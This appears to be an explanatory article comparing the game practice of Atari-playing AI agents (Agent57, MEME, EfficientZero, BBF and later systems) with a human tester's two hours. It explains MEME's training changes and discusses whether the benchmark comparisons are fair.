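Some respondents may have assumed a limit on practice because the survey's second reference for the difficulty of Frostbite is *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by Brenden Lake and colleagues. One of the paper's criticisms was that the deep Q-network learned slowly. The network had practiced for about 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the tester, and still scored less than a tenth as well in Frostbite. But the survey included only the paper's other criticism, about planning toward sub-goals, and set no limit on practice.

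### What people know before they start

Frame counts also leave out what the tester had learned before the two hours began. People who see Montezuma's Revenge for the first time already know that ladders are for climbing and that keys open doors. Agent57 starts training with no such knowledge, not even that the screen shows objects.

How much this human head start makes up for Agent57's extra practice depends on the game. A 25-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 146,000 hours, or 32 billion frames. That is far more than the 5 billion frames that were enough for 51 games, but less than half of the 78 billion that Skiing took. Agent57 also spent all 78 billion frames on Skiing itself, and no human has played the game for that long.

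John Carmack, who programmed the games Doom and Quake and now runs the AI company Keen Technologies, points out in his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that the usual 200 million frames mean playing day and night for over a month. He says that matching "a random grad student" who learned the game in about an hour "doesn't sound so impressive". But he is impressed when he compares the agent to a baby that opens its eyes just after birth and learns to play within a month.

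The comparison with a baby fits only the first game. Carmack argues that an agent that has spent weeks mastering dozens of games should learn the next one much faster, and that today's agents do not. DeepMind trained Agent57 from scratch on each game, so it had no chance to learn later games faster.

Newer systems that start with prior knowledge can learn some games very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In *Tycho* (2026), an agent based on the language model Opus 5 needed 38.8% as many actions as the human baseline across 25 of these games. This supports the view that prior knowledge accounts for much of the human lead in learning speed, though these puzzles don't test reflexes as Atari games do. A language model would also be an awkward candidate for the survey's task, because it has almost certainly read advice on how to play Montezuma's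 Revenge, which would reopen the dispute about game-specific knowledge.

### How MEME reduced the practice

DeepMind's researchers built MEME from Agent57 to reach the same baseline with less play. Their most important change concerns bootstrapping, the way the agent improves Q, its estimate of future reward. The agent compares this estimate with the reward that followed plus its estimate for a later moment. Agent57 takes the later estimate from an older copy of its network, which keeps learning stable but slow. It replaces the copy only every 1,500 updates, or about every five minutes, during which its 256 players get through at least 20 million frames. Information about a distant reward can't spread further back to the estimates for earlier moments until the copy is replaced.

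MEME uses the online network instead, meaning the one that is currently learning. This is faster but less stable, because every correction also changes the estimates that the agent learns from. MEME therefore has a trust region, a range around the older copy's estimate. It ignores a piece of experience if both of these conditions hold:

|Q − Q_old| > ασ

sign(Q − Q_old) ≠ sign(Q − G)

Q is the current estimate, Q_old is the older copy's estimate, G is the new value to learn from, σ is the typical size of the errors and α is a fixed setting. The first condition means the current estimate has moved far from the older copy's. The second means learning from G would push it further away. Suppose ασ is 2, the older copy's estimate for a move is 10 and the current estimate is 13. MEME then ignores a G of 15 but learns from a G of 11, which moves the estimate back toward 10. When the researchers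 removed the trust region and went back to using the older copy's estimates, performance fell more than when they removed any other part.

MEME also uses σ to balance training across its policies. Agent57 trains only the policy that played a given stretch of the game, while MEME trains all 16 of its policies on every stretch. The policies' value estimates differ greatly in size because each policy has its own exploration weight and discount factor. MEME divides each policy's errors by that policy's σ to keep policies with large values from dominating training.

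MEME also passes credit further back in time. Agent57's method tends to stop at a move the current policy would not make, while MEME continues if that move's estimated value is within about 1% of the preferred move's.

The network is deeper. Designers of deep networks usually add normalization layers to keep the network's signals in a workable range, but several common types made this agent worse, so the researchers left them out and rescaled the network's weights instead. They also let the estimates for points and novelty share most of the network again, partly undoing the split that had solved Surround for Agent57. In a test on the eight tuning games, even a single combined estimate did about as well, so the more stable agent may no longer need the split.

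The last main change is policy distillation. When two moves have almost the same estimated value, tiny updates can reverse their order, so the agent keeps switching between them. MEME trains an extra output to imitate the moves that the estimates favor, and the agent acts on that output. The output changes more slowly because it averages over many updates.

Together, these changes let MEME learn more from the same play. Its learner samples each stored stretch of play six times on average. The speeds that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give for Agent57 imply that its learner sampled each stretch only about 0.4 to 1.5 times, depending again on what a step means.

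### What MEME achieved

According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, MEME was above the human baseline on 54 games after 200 million frames and passed it on all 57 within 390 million. Those 390 million frames equal 75 days of continuous play. At the reported speed of 12,970 frames a second, they took a little over eight hours.

The "200x" in the title compares the slowest game for each agent. On average, MEME needed 63 times fewer frames per game than Agent57, and in the median game 35 times fewer. The reduction ranged from 9 times in Road Runner to 721 times in Skiing. MEME therefore needed about 108 million frames for Skiing, or three weeks of play, which is still 250 times the tester's two hours of practice. Skiing was the only game for which Agent57 needed more hours than a person has for leisure in a lifetime, so no game takes MEME that long.

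The result is also more reliable than Agent57's. The researchers repeatedly picked three of MEME's six training runs at random and averaged their scores after a billion frames, and the 95% interval for the number of games won was 57 to 57. However, MEME's median human-normalized score was lower, at 1,185% against 1,933% for Agent57, which had 90 times as much play.

The researchers also tested whether agents rely on memorizing sequences of moves in a deterministic emulator. They made the emulator repeat the previous move at random, and MEME still passed the baseline on all 57 games after 505 million frames. Its average score fell somewhat. They suspect this is because the network that predicts the agent's moves from the screen was trained on wrong labels whenever the emulator ignored a move. MEME's success makes it unlikely that methods of this kind depend on memorization.

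MEME only partly answers the objection about tuning. The researchers chose its hyperparameters on eight of the 57 games: Frostbite, H.E.R.O., Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Skiing, Solaris, Surround and Tennis. The other 49 were a fairer test of the new settings, and they include Private Eye, where Agent57's win was doubtful. But MEME inherited much of its design from Agent57, which DeepMind had developed with all 57 games in mind.

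### Two hours for the agent as well

A stricter test gives the agent about as much practice as the tester had. Researchers call it Atari 100k, after its limit of 100,000 decisions, which equals 400,000 frames or 111 minutes. It covers only 26 games and leaves out most of those that require difficult exploration. It includes Frostbite and Private Eye but not Skiing, Solaris, Pitfall or Montezuma's Revenge.

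EfficientZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead, was the first agent to beat the human on average under this limit. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that it had a median human-normalized score of 116% and beat the human in 14 of the 26 games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, which does no planning but has a much larger network than earlier agents of its type. The paper reports an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of all scores) of 104.5% for BBF and 102% for EfficientZero, though BBF beat the human in only 12 games.

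Both agents thus reach human level on average but lose about half of the games. In nine of the 26 games, none of the agents that Schwarzer and colleagues compared beat the baseline. In Frostbite, one of the nine, EfficientZero scored 296 and BBF 2,385, while the tester scored 4,335. In Private Eye, neither agent reached 100 points, while the tester scored 69,571.

Progress since then has been modest. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised the median to 129%, so its agent beat the baseline in at least 13 games. *Simulus* (2025) came close to EfficientZero and BBF with an interquartile mean of 99%. EMERALD, the agent in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), beat the baseline in 11 games. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 157% but a median of only 71%, so its agent beat the baseline in at most 13 games.

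*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, November 2026) combined five BBF networks and averaged their estimates. This raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96% but took about eight times as much computation. Both figures come from training with fewer updates per decision than the full 2023 version of BBF, which still has the higher score.

With two hours of play, no agent appears to have passed the baseline on all of these 26 games, let alone all 57. Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF on 55 games with randomly repeated moves. BBF roughly matched the deep Q-network, which had practiced 500 times as long, but the 29 additional games were clearly harder for BBF.

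The main obstacle is exploration. An agent cannot learn which moves earn points if it never earns any, and in some games random play almost never scores within two hours. This happens even in Freeway, one of the 26 games, where a chicken scores only by crossing the whole road. *DyMoDreamer* got around this by making the agent's moves much less random in Freeway alone, but a strict reading of "no game-specific knowledge" forbids that kind of separate setting. For Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, Carmack estimates that agents are still orders of magnitude less efficient than people.
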